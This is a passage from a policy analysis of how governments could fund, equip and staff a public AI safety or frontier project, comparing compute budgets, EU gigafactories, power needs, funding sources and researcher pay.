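Private spending has reached the scale that Berg and Ho imagined for a government. Their budget of $244 billion a year comes to $732 billion over three years, and Anthropic alone has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, though these may run for longer than three years. If the largest training run has followed Epoch AI's trend, companies will reach about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027 without any national project. An Apollo-sized budget alone would therefore no longer put a government far ahead of the companies. A government could still get further by combining the companies' chips under one project, which Berg and Ho think would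 bring progress forward by about a year even with no extra money.

### A European plan from 2024

The plan that Juijn and colleagues wrote for CFG is smaller and more detailed. To compete with the leading companies by 2026, they estimated, a European laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two B200 chips. Their estimate of €30–35 billion over three years rests on a total of €31.5 billion, made up of:

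| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Superchips, at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

Their stated assumptions about power use and prices give an energy cost of only about €0.9 billion. But the difference is small compared with the cost of hardware, which makes up nearly four-fifths of the total if buildings are included.

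The plan would have put the chips at one to five sites, because chips in a large training run exchange data constantly and long distances slow the exchange. With five sites, each would have had 40,000 superchips, which CFG thought was enough to train models like the ones that companies were developing in 2024.

The planned 400,000 chips were a reasonable number at the time. If a B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, they could complete 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is about the size of the largest training run in mid-2026 on Epoch AI's trend. But nobody bought the chips, and a laboratory with the same goal would now need more. CFG allowed €24.5 billion for hardware and buildings. If spending on the largest runs keeps tripling each year, a project would need about €74 billion to compete in 2027 and €220 billion in 2028. Faster chips do not reduce this cost, because competing companies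 buy them too.

The figures are less outdated for a project that accepts being behind the frontier. A laboratory with 400,000 chips would have plenty of compute for safety experiments and for training its own models a year or two behind the frontier. It would also need staff who could use the chips well, and CFG's budget pays for 3,000 such staff for all three years.

### Buying or renting

A project that buys its chips controls who can reach the machines, but it has to pay for them whether or not it uses them. At Berg and Ho's 2025 prices, an H100 and its share of the surrounding hardware cost about $45,000. If hardware makes up 80% of the total cost and the chip lasts four years, or about 35,000 hours, each GPU-hour costs

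$45,000 ÷ 0.8 ÷ 35,000 ≈ $1.60.

A fleet of 11,400 chips would cost about $640 million over its lifetime, well over half of EFAI's opening budget. Each hour of useful work costs $1.60 if the chips are always busy, but $3.20 if they stand idle half the time. If renting cost, say, $2.50 an hour, buying would be cheaper for a project that kept its chips busy more than 64% of the time. A new laboratory would probably not manage this in its first year, when it has few researchers and has not settled on its experiments.

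Renting also lets a project move to faster chips when they appear. If a project instead buys hardware that loses its value evenly over four years, half that value will be gone after two. Juijn and colleagues argue that a failed project could recover most of its investment in infrastructure by renting the chips to companies and universities. That is plausible while computing is scarce, but if the AI industry ran into trouble, many other owners would also be trying to rent out their chips.

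The main objection to renting is the loss of control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud market, and Google is itself a frontier developer. A public laboratory that trained its models on Google's machines would rely on a competitor to protect its weights and to keep serving it when computing ran short. Juijn and colleagues also object that renting from foreign companies would leave Europe dependent on them. But a laboratory that tests other people's models, or publishes its own, has fewer secrets to protect, so it could rent with little risk. A sensible project might rent first and buy only when it knows which work needs protection.

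### Public supercomputers

States already own supercomputers they could lend to a project without a new budget. In the EU, EuroHPC has deployed 12. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, and that a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, will arrive in 2027. The world ranking measures the high-precision arithmetic that physicists need for simulations, so a high rank does not guarantee that a machine is good for training AI.

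In 2024 Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips on EuroHPC's machines, most of them from older generations. Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of that year. Europe has since expanded its machines under a programme of "AI factories", public computing centres that support start-ups and researchers, and the largest now has about 25,000 advanced processors, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. In a year those processors provide

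25,000 × 8,760 ≈ 219 million GPU-hours.

EFAI's allowance would take up nearly half of the largest factory, or smaller shares of several. Either way, the states would have to turn away some of the scientists and companies now competing for this time. A long training run is hard to fit on a shared machine because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and other users can't have them back at short notice. The states can offer 100 million hours without providing any block of time large enough for a serious run, so their final agreement with EFAI should cover this.

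### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU is responding to the shortage with a larger class of computing centre, the AI gigafactory. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gave gigafactories a legal basis in January 2026, and describes the existing factories as suited mainly to "middle-range AI models". EuroHPC invited bids in July. Four sites are planned with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) by Open Future, a digital policy think tank.

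The total would be at least 600,000 chips for a little over €30 billion. That is about the sum CFG asked for, with 50% more chips. But CFG wanted a single laboratory with one research programme, whereas the gigafactories will be separate businesses serving many customers. The tender describes their business model as "predominantly industrial, market-driven", and the Commission expects each to cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

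Private consortia will build and operate the centres. Under the regulation, the EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of a centre's computing equipment, or promise to buy computing time of the same value, and the participating states must at least match its contribution. EuroHPC chose to buy computing time, so the consortia have to finance construction themselves, but they know that public bodies will be customers for at least five years.

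The public gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. If the EU buys the full 17% of a site with 75,000 chips, it receives

75,000 × 8,760 × 0.17 ≈ 112 million GPU-hours a year,

slightly more than EFAI's entire allowance. With the states' matching share, one medium-sized gigafactory could supply EFAI twice over. This would be a much more convenient source than time on several supercomputers, since the chips would be new and in one place.

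A public AI project could get computing time from EuroHPC in three ways. The regulation gives free access to users from public-law bodies, allows EuroHPC to reserve time for strategic and security-related work, and provides for a competition that would give free time to developers of open frontier models. Those developers must make their models widely available, so a laboratory that might need to withhold dangerous weights would do better to use one of the other routes. None of the routes is reserved for safety research, but EuroHPC's board has enough discretion to count such research as strategic.

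Public bodies will have less influence over how other customers use the machines. A committee of the Commission and the paying states must approve certain decisions, such as a change in a gigafactory's ownership or purpose, or a worrying access agreement with a foreign company. The regulation does not require the committee to approve the training of a potentially dangerous model, although the contract for each site could add that requirement. Open Future is mainly concerned about who the customers will be. The tender allows the large American cloud companies to act as anchor customers, with considerable autonomy over the capacity they buy. Europe could end up subsidising centres that depend on these companies while it is trying to reduce its own reliance on them.

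The programme has had a slow start. In October the Commission extended EuroHPC's bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit at the last minute, so the lack of early bids means little by itself. But on 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the four smaller sites again, to 4 February 2027, because member states needed more time to finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Some companies are clearly interested. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton formed a consortium in November, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

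EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says the centres should open within 18 months of selection. If EuroHPC picks the winners in early 2027, the first would open in the second half of 2028. The four smaller sites could open with only 25,000 chips each, because their first phase need only match today's largest AI factory. Most of the public money for the second phase depends on an EU budget that member states have not yet agreed.

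Even at full size, a large gigafactory would be well behind the frontier. With 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, it could complete a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a little less than Grok 3 used. With chips five times as fast, it would reach 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a quarter of the trend's value for December 2026 and a much smaller share of what companies will be using by 2028. Both figures assume that one project has the whole site for the full 100 days. A safety laboratory could do excellent work with that much compute, but a laboratory that governments had asked to match the best companies would need more.

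### Chip supply and priority by law

A project also needs a manufacturer to sell it chips, and it competes for them with customers that order millions every year. Regulation 2026/150 allows EuroHPC to negotiate framework contracts for AI processors, which every gigafactory could then use. Buying for seven sites together should get a better price and earlier delivery than buying for one. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026), but such letters rarely oblige a company to deliver anything by a particular date.

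All three companies are American, which exposes the gigafactories to export controls, rules under which a company needs its government's permission to sell certain goods abroad. If the US government refused permission, a framework contract would not help. Chips that a project owned and kept in Europe would keep working, while an American cloud company might have to end a rental agreement at once. An owner that replaces a quarter of its chips each year would still have half of them after two years without deliveries. That would be long enough to finish a research programme, but the project would fall further behind the frontier throughout. European governments could respond by applying pressure through ASML, but they would risk a trade dispute with an ally.

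The US government has a stronger option at home, where the Defense Production Act lets it require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's. It did so more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. The original Manhattan Project had a similar right, known as an AAA priority. Berg and Ho mention the act mainly as a way to get power equipment quickly, but a national AI project could also try to use it for chips.

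An order of this kind redirects chips that factories already make but doesn't increase the number made. If the government took the next million chips, companies would have a million fewer, and their projects would slow down. Some safety advocates might welcome the slowdown, but the companies would have good reason to challenge the orders in court. The act also has less force abroad, since an American official can't order a Taiwanese factory to put one customer first. A government that relied on these orders would therefore still need cooperation from Taiwan, and probably from the companies whose chips it was taking.

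### Power

Chips can't run until the site has enough electricity, and a power station can take longer to build than a computing centre. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, whereas Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts (GW) normally take about five years. The table shows how the problem grows with the size of the project. The third column assumes chips as fast as an H100 at 40% utilisation, and newer chips would raise its figures. The power figures combine assumptions about consumption and cooling from Berg and Ho and from CFG.

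| Plan | Chips | FLOP in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI's planned allowance | 11,400 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 16 megawatts (MW) |
| One large EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | About 150 MW |
| CFG's 2024 plan | 400,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | About 590 MW |
| Berg and Ho's national project | Equivalent of 27 million | 9.3 × 10²⁸ | 7.4 GW |

Existing computing centres can supply the power for a project of EFAI's size, but CFG's plan would need the full output of a medium-sized power station. Energy accounts for less than 5% of CFG's budget, and even a doubling of electricity prices would add only €1.5 billion. Finding sites with a spare grid connection is harder than paying for the electricity. CFG therefore suggests placing the machines near hydroelectric or nuclear plants while the researchers work in an attractive city.

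The American project would need more power than the 5.7 GW New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think it could get this by 2027, because companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity that year. They estimate that enough generators would cost about $8 billion, so a project spending $244 billion a year could pay several times the normal price for faster delivery. It could also build on a site that was already growing. Developers planned 3.4 GW at Abilene in Texas and 4.5 GW at Homer City in Pennsylvania, and the government could get the rest of the power from nearby plants.

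Their 7.4 GW estimate may be too low. It scales power down to 40% of the maximum, matching the utilisation assumed in the FLOP calculation, but a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic usually draws far more than 40% of its maximum power, since moving data also takes electricity. Without that reduction, the same assumptions give about 18 GW, more than twice the new gas capacity planned for 2027. In that case, the project could spread the training run over several regions, which would make it somewhat slower, or wait for more power stations.

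## Paying for it without revenue

A company that trains a good model can sell access to it and use those sales to attract investment, which buys chips for the next model. A public project that trains an equally good model earns little from it, so its managers have to persuade governments to pay again, and past success doesn't guarantee that they will. CERN's physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. Yet when CERN's Council added a larger accelerator to its plans in May 2026, the management still had to find political support and funding before a decision due by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

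Companies have to satisfy their funders too. In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but total sales and profits fell short of forecasts and its shares lost almost 13% in a day (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Shareholders only have to compare one investment with another, while a finance minister has to compare an AI laboratory with hospitals, tanks and pensions, and may be out of office before the laboratory produces anything.

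### What companies and governments spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's spending that quarter, for example, went outside its cloud business. But the total leaves out salaries, which the CERN figure below includes.

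| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Capital investment by the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| Apollo at its peak, 0.8% of US national income | $244 billion at 2025 income |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, 0.4% of US national income | $122 billion at 2025 income |
| EU research programme, proposed for 2028–2034 | €25 billion |
| Digital part of the EU's proposed competitiveness fund, 2028–2034 | €7.4 billion |
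| CERN's member states, 2026 | 1.23 billion Swiss francs |

The EU figures are seven-year totals divided by seven. The Commission has asked for €234.3 billion for a European Competitiveness Fund, including €51.5 billion for "digital leadership", according to the European Parliament's *European Competitiveness Fund*. It also wants €175.3 billion for the research programme Horizon Europe, up from €93.5 billion in the current period (Kroet, 2025). News stories about a €410 billion fund add the two together. AI is only one of several technologies that could draw on the digital money, and Horizon Europe pays for everything from cancer research to batteries.

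At $1.15 to the euro, the four companies invest as much in a little over four days as the EU would give to all digital technology in a year. They match the yearly contributions of CERN's members in about 18 hours.

Rich states could still afford a large project. The companies' spending equals about 2.4% of US national income, three times Apollo's peak share, and the US paid for Apollo while fighting the Vietnam War. The €30–35 billion that CFG asked for would cost the EU's members about 0.06% of their combined national income a year for three years.

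The EU's institutions have much less money to spare than its member states, because their budget is only about 1% of national income and most of it is already allocated. An effort on Apollo's scale would take four-fifths of that budget.

### The contest for the EU's next budget

On 18 November 2026, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists from all 27 member states published an open letter asking EU leaders for a dedicated AI budget. They included the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and DeepL, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports that they want less red tape, more capital for growing companies, AI money within both the competitiveness fund and the research programme, a yearly progress review by EU leaders, and a set of AI institutes. The institutes come closest to a public AI project. Scientists would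 lead them, and the EU and member states would share the cost.

The signatories complained about "featherweight budgets" but did not name a sum. They also warned that whatever the EU fails to secure in the current talks will not exist before 2035 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*). This is largely true of very large sums, since the seven-year budget sets spending ceilings that governments find hard to raise later. It is less true of small sums, since the EU started RAISE and helped launch EFAI in the middle of the current budget period.

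Giving the signatories what they ask for might do little for safety. Their subject is competitiveness, and several of them run companies that could expect some of the money. They also want the AI allocation to attract several times as much private investment, which would favour work that investors think will sell.

Three days after the letter, European Council president António Costa proposed cutting the whole 2028–2034 budget by nearly €200 billion, or 10%, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). If the digital money took an average cut, it would lose about €5 billion. The European Parliament's negotiators rejected the plan, which would set the budget at 0.97% of national income, down from the 1.11% that governments agreed in 2020. One of them, Siegfried Mureșan, said the plan could not pay for new priorities such as innovation without affecting farming and poorer regions, according to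 The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). Costa promised to keep national contributions "reasonable", according to The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (2026). The leaders then met and failed to agree, Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported. A new AI laboratory would have to compete for money in these talks without the backing of farmers or regions.

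### Seven ways to pay

National parliaments can supply the largest sums, and can do so within months when politicians feel threatened. The US Congress paid for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. But parliaments vote on budgets every year. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and then fell for most of a decade. Congress also rarely passes its spending bills on time, and until it does, agencies normally continue at the previous year's level and can't start new programmes. This kind of funding gives influence to legislators, who like to see jobs in their own districts and results they can show before the next vote. A laboratory that depends on them might have to prepare a demonstration every year, which could distract it almost as much as quarterly reports to shareholders would.

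Treaty contributions arrive more steadily, because a government that wants to pay less has to persuade the other members or leave. In 2026 CERN's members owe between 2.1 million Swiss francs (Estonia) and 252 million (Germany). If the same countries split the cost of CFG's plan in the same proportions, Germany would pay about €2.2 billion a year and Estonia €18 million. Five countries pay almost two-thirds of CERN's contributions, so the system depends on those five continuing to pay. Britain seriously considered leaving in the 1980s to save money. The main drawback of a treaty is the time it takes to agree one. Members gain influence through their votes, though at CERN those who pay more don't get extra votes.

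Governments could instead tax the AI industry and reserve the income for the project. OpenAI and Anthropic's last reported annualized revenues total about $115 billion, so a 1% levy on their worldwide sales would raise about $1.15 billion. A single country could tax only the sales within its borders. A 1% levy on the four big companies' capital investment would raise over $7 billion, but most of it would go to the US, where they do most of their building.

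Costa's plan includes a 3% levy on digital services, which von der Leyen said had "broad support" among EU leaders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). But the money would go into the general budget, and a new EU revenue source needs every member state's approval. The levy may also provoke the US. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. One advantage of a levy is that companies have to pay it without getting a seat on a safety laboratory's board. However, its yield would rise and fall with the industry, so the laboratory would lose income if AI companies slowed down, even if the laboratory had advised them to.

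Public shareholdings would create a worse conflict of interest, because the government would lose money whenever its own laboratory found a serious fault in the models of a company whose shares it held. A government that owned $50 billion of AI shares and spent 3% of their value each year, about the rate at which Norway draws on its oil fund, would have $1.5 billion a year, roughly what CERN's members pay. But share prices are volatile, as Alphabet's investors found in October, and fast-growing companies seldom pay dividends, so the government might have to sell shares in a bad year. The EU is planning a €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to invest in technology companies. Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that the EU meets its targets when it buys an asset or guarantees a market, but misses them when it relies on private investors, as this fund would.

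Philanthropy is the quickest source, since one rich person can decide in a few weeks. It is also small and hard to predict. LawZero's $30 million was a generous start for 15 people but would pay for less than a month of CERN. Donors can also have indirect influence. Jaan Tallinn, one of LawZero's donors, led Anthropic's first big investment round. Nobody has shown that this affects LawZero's research, but a laboratory that judges Anthropic's models would be better off without the possible conflict of interest.

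Corporate sponsors can give more. EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year, though only for five years, and companies can sign such agreements much faster than states can sign a treaty. A sponsor that sells chips or cloud services has an interest in what the laboratory buys, and one that provides much of the money can influence decisions by hesitating to renew. Juijn and colleagues would accept company money only after strict screening, but a limit on each sponsor's share of the budget would do more to reduce dependence on the sponsors that pass.

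Licensing income usually comes late and amounts to little. American universities' licence income equals only a few percent of what they spend on research. A public project with a popular model might do much better, but it would then be tempted to please its customers. A government could remove most of that temptation by sending the income to the treasury instead of the laboratory.

### Two five-year budgets

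How much these sources have to cover depends on the mission. The table compares a safety laboratory with 10,000 chips to a project near the frontier with 500,000. The chip price and power use are based on Berg and Ho's 2025 figures, and the four-year chip life is based on CFG's figure. All other inputs are round-number assumptions, and prices are assumed to stay constant.

| Item | Assumption | Safety laboratory | Near-frontier project |
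|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and connections | $45,000 per chip | $450 million | $22.5 billion |
| Site and cooling | 20% of chip cost | $90 million | $4.5 billion |
| Electricity | 1.4 kilowatts per chip, $0.10 per kilowatt-hour | $61 million | $3.1 billion |
| Staff | 300 or 3,000 people at $500,000 a year each | $750 million | $7.5 billion |
| Replacement chips | A quarter of the chips each year from the second year | $450 million | $22.5 billion |
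| Security, software and other costs | $40 million or $400 million a year | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Total over five years | | About $2 billion | About $62 billion |

The safety laboratory would cost about $400 million a year, or 5% of the digital funding the Commission has proposed. The near-frontier project would cost $12.4 billion a year, nearly one and a half times the full proposed amount. A European government that says it wants the larger project is therefore implicitly promising national money.

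Replacement costs as much as the original chips in both budgets, and politicians can easily overlook it because it comes after the project opens. The estimate depends on how long chips last. Fitzgerald quotes Google as expecting its servers and networking equipment to generally last six years. Replacing a sixth of the chips each year instead of a quarter would save the laboratory $150 million and the larger project $7.5 billion, though their researchers would have to use older machines.

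The laboratory's spending would also be uneven. It would need about $740 million in its first year and $315 million in each later year, so a level grant of $400 million a year would not cover the first year. Renting chips would spread their cost evenly. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, running 10,000 chips constantly would cost $219 million a year, or $1.1 billion over five years, close to the $1.05 billion the laboratory would spend to buy, house, power and replace its own. A laboratory funded by annual grants might reasonably rent for this reason alone.

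For the larger project, the total in the table buys only a good start. If it bought its chips in 2027, it would be roughly a year behind the leading companies, on the spending trend described earlier. Replacement at constant cost would double its computing power by the fifth year if chips improved by 30% a year for the same money. The companies would have moved much further. If their spending kept tripling each year, a project that wanted to stay one year behind would need hardware in its fifth year worth

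$27 billion × 3⁴ ≈ $2.2 trillion.

Fitzgerald estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have invested just over $2 trillion in their entire histories. The trend will presumably break before then. But even if spending grew by only 50% a year, the project would need $137 billion of hardware by the fifth year, about five times what it started with. Parliament would have to be willing to approve that budget as well as the first.

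### The Superconducting Super Collider

The US Congress was not willing to do this for a particle accelerator. President Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider in January 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. Its underground ring was to be 87 kilometres long, more than three times the length of CERN's. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after workers had dug about 23 kilometres of tunnel in Texas and the project had spent around $2 billion. By then the estimated cost had passed $11 billion.

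The rising cost was only one of the reasons Congress cancelled the collider. About half the states had competed to host it, and once Texas won, representatives from the others had less reason to vote for it. Many new members had arrived in Congress in 1993 promising to reduce the deficit. The Cold War was over, so competing with the Soviet Union in physics no longer mattered much. The government had also counted on well over a billion dollars from other countries, mainly Japan, and received almost none of it. It had first presented the collider as a way to restore American leadership, which gave Japan little reason to contribute.

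An AI project would face some of these pressures more strongly. The collider's estimated cost grew by about 15% a year. If an AI project's costs grew as fast as spending on frontier training has, it would see the same 2.5-fold increase in about ten months. Choosing a single site would create the same problem with the losing regions, which is an argument for CFG's plan to spread out the computing centres.

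The finished quarter of the tunnel had little use after cancellation, but a government could rent out or sell a cancelled AI laboratory's chips. This would protect taxpayers, but it would also make the project easier to cancel. Most of the researchers would go to AI companies, and somebody would have to keep guarding any dangerous model weights after the funding for guards ended.

### Pledges that do not arrive

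Private money can fail in a different way, and OpenAI is the best-known case in AI. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders announced $1 billion in commitments, but by its account it received about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a company that could offer investors a capped profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020.

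The missing donations were probably not the only reason OpenAI became a commercial company. Its founders had said at the outset that they would spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the first few years, and its leaders later concluded that frontier research would need far more than donors were likely to give. Even if the full amount had arrived, OpenAI might still have made the change a few years later, because its mission needed more money every year and only customers and investors could supply it.

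A public laboratory with a budget gap could take the same path in small steps. A ministry cuts the grant by a tenth, and a cloud company offers free computing in return for early use of the results. The researchers then move from a general test for deception to a tool that the company wants. Each step may be a sensible way to save jobs. Founders can reduce the risk by hiring only with money already in the laboratory's account and by deciding in advance which work to drop if a contribution fails to arrive. If they wait until the money runs out, managers will probably keep whatever work has a paying partner.

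### The case for a small, steady budget

A year after the American collider was cancelled, CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider. CERN paid for it largely out of its ordinary annual budget. When members cut their contributions and costs rose, CERN borrowed money and finished the collider later than planned. Particle physicists could accept the delay because nobody else was building a comparable machine.

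A frontier AI project couldn't wait like this, but a safety laboratory could tolerate some delay. If training costs keep falling tenfold every two years, a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $32 million to match three years later, or 20 million GPU-hours on owned chips. The laboratory's 10,000 chips could do this training in about 12 weeks. The laboratory could then study the model's internals and publish its findings, on a budget small enough to survive a change of government.

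It is easy to overstate how far costs have fallen. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous for training strong models cheaply, but the Centre for Future Generations points out that it still needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars, comparable to what Western laboratories have. The centre had a reason to stress this, since it was arguing for a large European project. A small laboratory that copies published methods can spend much less, but it will be studying a three-year-old model.

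Pay is the weakest assumption in the laboratory's budget. Staff already account for more than a third of the cost, at $500,000 each, and that figure has to cover pensions, taxes and offices as well as salaries. If the researchers it needs cost twice as much, the five-year total rises from $2 billion to $2.75 billion. Most governments would find it easier to provide the extra money than to permit such salaries.

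## Hiring and keeping researchers

The number of such salaries a government must permit depends on the project's mission. Any project needs research leaders to decide which experiments are worth running, and most need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working on one job. Safety researchers look for flaws in models, and security specialists protect the weights and methods from theft. In the table below, the totals of 300 and 3,000 come from the two budgets above, and the other figures are rough estimates.

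| Mission | Research leaders | Engineers | Safety and other researchers | Security specialists | Other staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research on other people's models | 15 | 60 | 150 | 25 | 50 | 300 |
| Open models and services | 10 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 250 |
| Trustworthy model behind the frontier | 25 | 200 | 250 | 75 | 150 | 700 |
| The frontier itself | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 400 | 600 | 3,000 |

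Engineers with experience of the largest training runs are probably the scarcest. One failed chip can stop a whole run until somebody restarts it from a saved copy. People mostly learn to prevent this by working on large runs, and few organisations outside the leading companies have them. OpenAI has advertised a job in London, *Researcher, Training*, for someone to improve the design and training of its flagship models. A public laboratory training its own models there would be trying to hire the same people.

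Universities train many AI researchers but keep few of them. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies offered them far more computing power as well as higher pay, so better academic salaries alone would probably not have reversed the trend.

### The pay gap

OpenAI's British company employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Wages made up £87 million and shares £168 million, together about £2.3 million a person, up from £1.1 million a year earlier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), citing the *Guardian*. Pay in America is similar. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based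 compensation on average*, called that average the highest for any technology start-up in history. Anthropic spends over $100,000 a month per employee, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

Public employers in London pay far less. The table includes posts at the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre for AI, and at DSIT, the ministry responsible for AISI. The American salaries come from visa filings reported by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

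| Employer and post | Annual pay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, London average, 2025 | £2.3 million | Wages and shares |
| OpenAI, US researchers, late 2025 | $245,000–685,000 | Base salary only |
| Anthropic, average, 2026 | Over $1.2 million | Staff cost |
| AISI, Chief Research Officer, 2026 | £230,000–240,000 | Salary |
| AISI, most technical staff, 2026 | £65,000–145,000 | Salary and allowance |
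| Alan Turing Institute, language-model post | £96,000–115,000 | Salary |
| DSIT, deputy director of an AI research unit | £81,000 | Salary |

British professors typically earn around £100,000. International organisations pay better, but even the EU's most senior officials earn only about €300,000 a year.

OpenAI's average pay in London, including shares, is 16 times the £145,000 at the top of AISI's normal range. Shares account for much of the difference, and employees of a private company can't always sell them. But wages alone average £790,000, more than five times AISI's top figure, and that average includes sales and government-affairs staff, who usually earn less than the top researchers.

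In 2025 Meta reportedly offered researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join a new laboratory. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making such offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a bonus that large and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, so high pay evidently does not guarantee that people stay.

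In the same data, Anthropic's researchers have a median tenure of only 0.8 years. Rapid hiring could explain this without high turnover, since its research staff had grown by about 150%. If 100 researchers become 250 within a year, at least 60% of them are new, so the median must be below one year even if nobody leaves.

宁 argues that companies pay so much because one good decision about a training run can save them a large amount of money on computing. A public project could make the same calculation. The near-frontier budget above includes about $10.5 billion a year for chips, buildings and electricity, so an engineer who makes the machines 1% more productive is worth $105 million a year. Paying that engineer $3 million would be good value for taxpayers. In the safety laboratory, the same improvement would be worth $2.1 million, which might justify one or two exceptional salaries but not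 paying all staff at that level.

### The AI Security Institute as an employer

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best test of whether a government can hire researchers without matching what AI companies pay. According to its *About* page, it began in November 2023, now has more than 100 technical staff, and receives £66 million a year. Paying 100 people the average for OpenAI's London staff would cost £232 million a year, three and a half times AISI's budget.

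The AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a large "technical allowance" to ordinary civil-service salaries. At the highest normal grade in AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The government also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, about £21,600 a year at this grade. The allowance nearly doubles a specialist's pay without raising everyone else's. According to the advert, the job is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. AISI's *Chief Research Officer* advert goes further, but for only one job.

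AISI also obtained an exemption from normal hiring rules. British law generally requires departments to fill civil-service posts by fair and open competition, which takes time. Leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission therefore let AISI hire small groups without an open competition for agreed types of job, provided candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report regularly on its use of these exemptions. The commission later expanded the scheme and offered it to other organisations.

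These measures brought in people who could earn much more elsewhere. AISI's technology chief, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Many of their colleagues had given up multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) also judge that AISI has been effective at bringing top technical talent into government.

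AISI's growth of 100 people in about two and a half years averages 40 a year. At that pace, a safety laboratory would need more than seven years to reach 300 people, and a near-frontier project would need 75 years to reach 3,000. AISI may not have wanted to grow faster, so these figures are only a warning. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, a former AISI trainer, says the number of safety staff in public bodies is not growing as fast as private AI research.

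Keeping people may be harder than attracting them. The exemptions cover fixed periods. For example, AISI's Head of Testing had approval for 24 months, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). A laboratory of 300 whose staff stay two years on average has to hire 150 people a year to keep its size, or 75 if they stay four years. Short terms also suit testing better than a research programme that may take five years.

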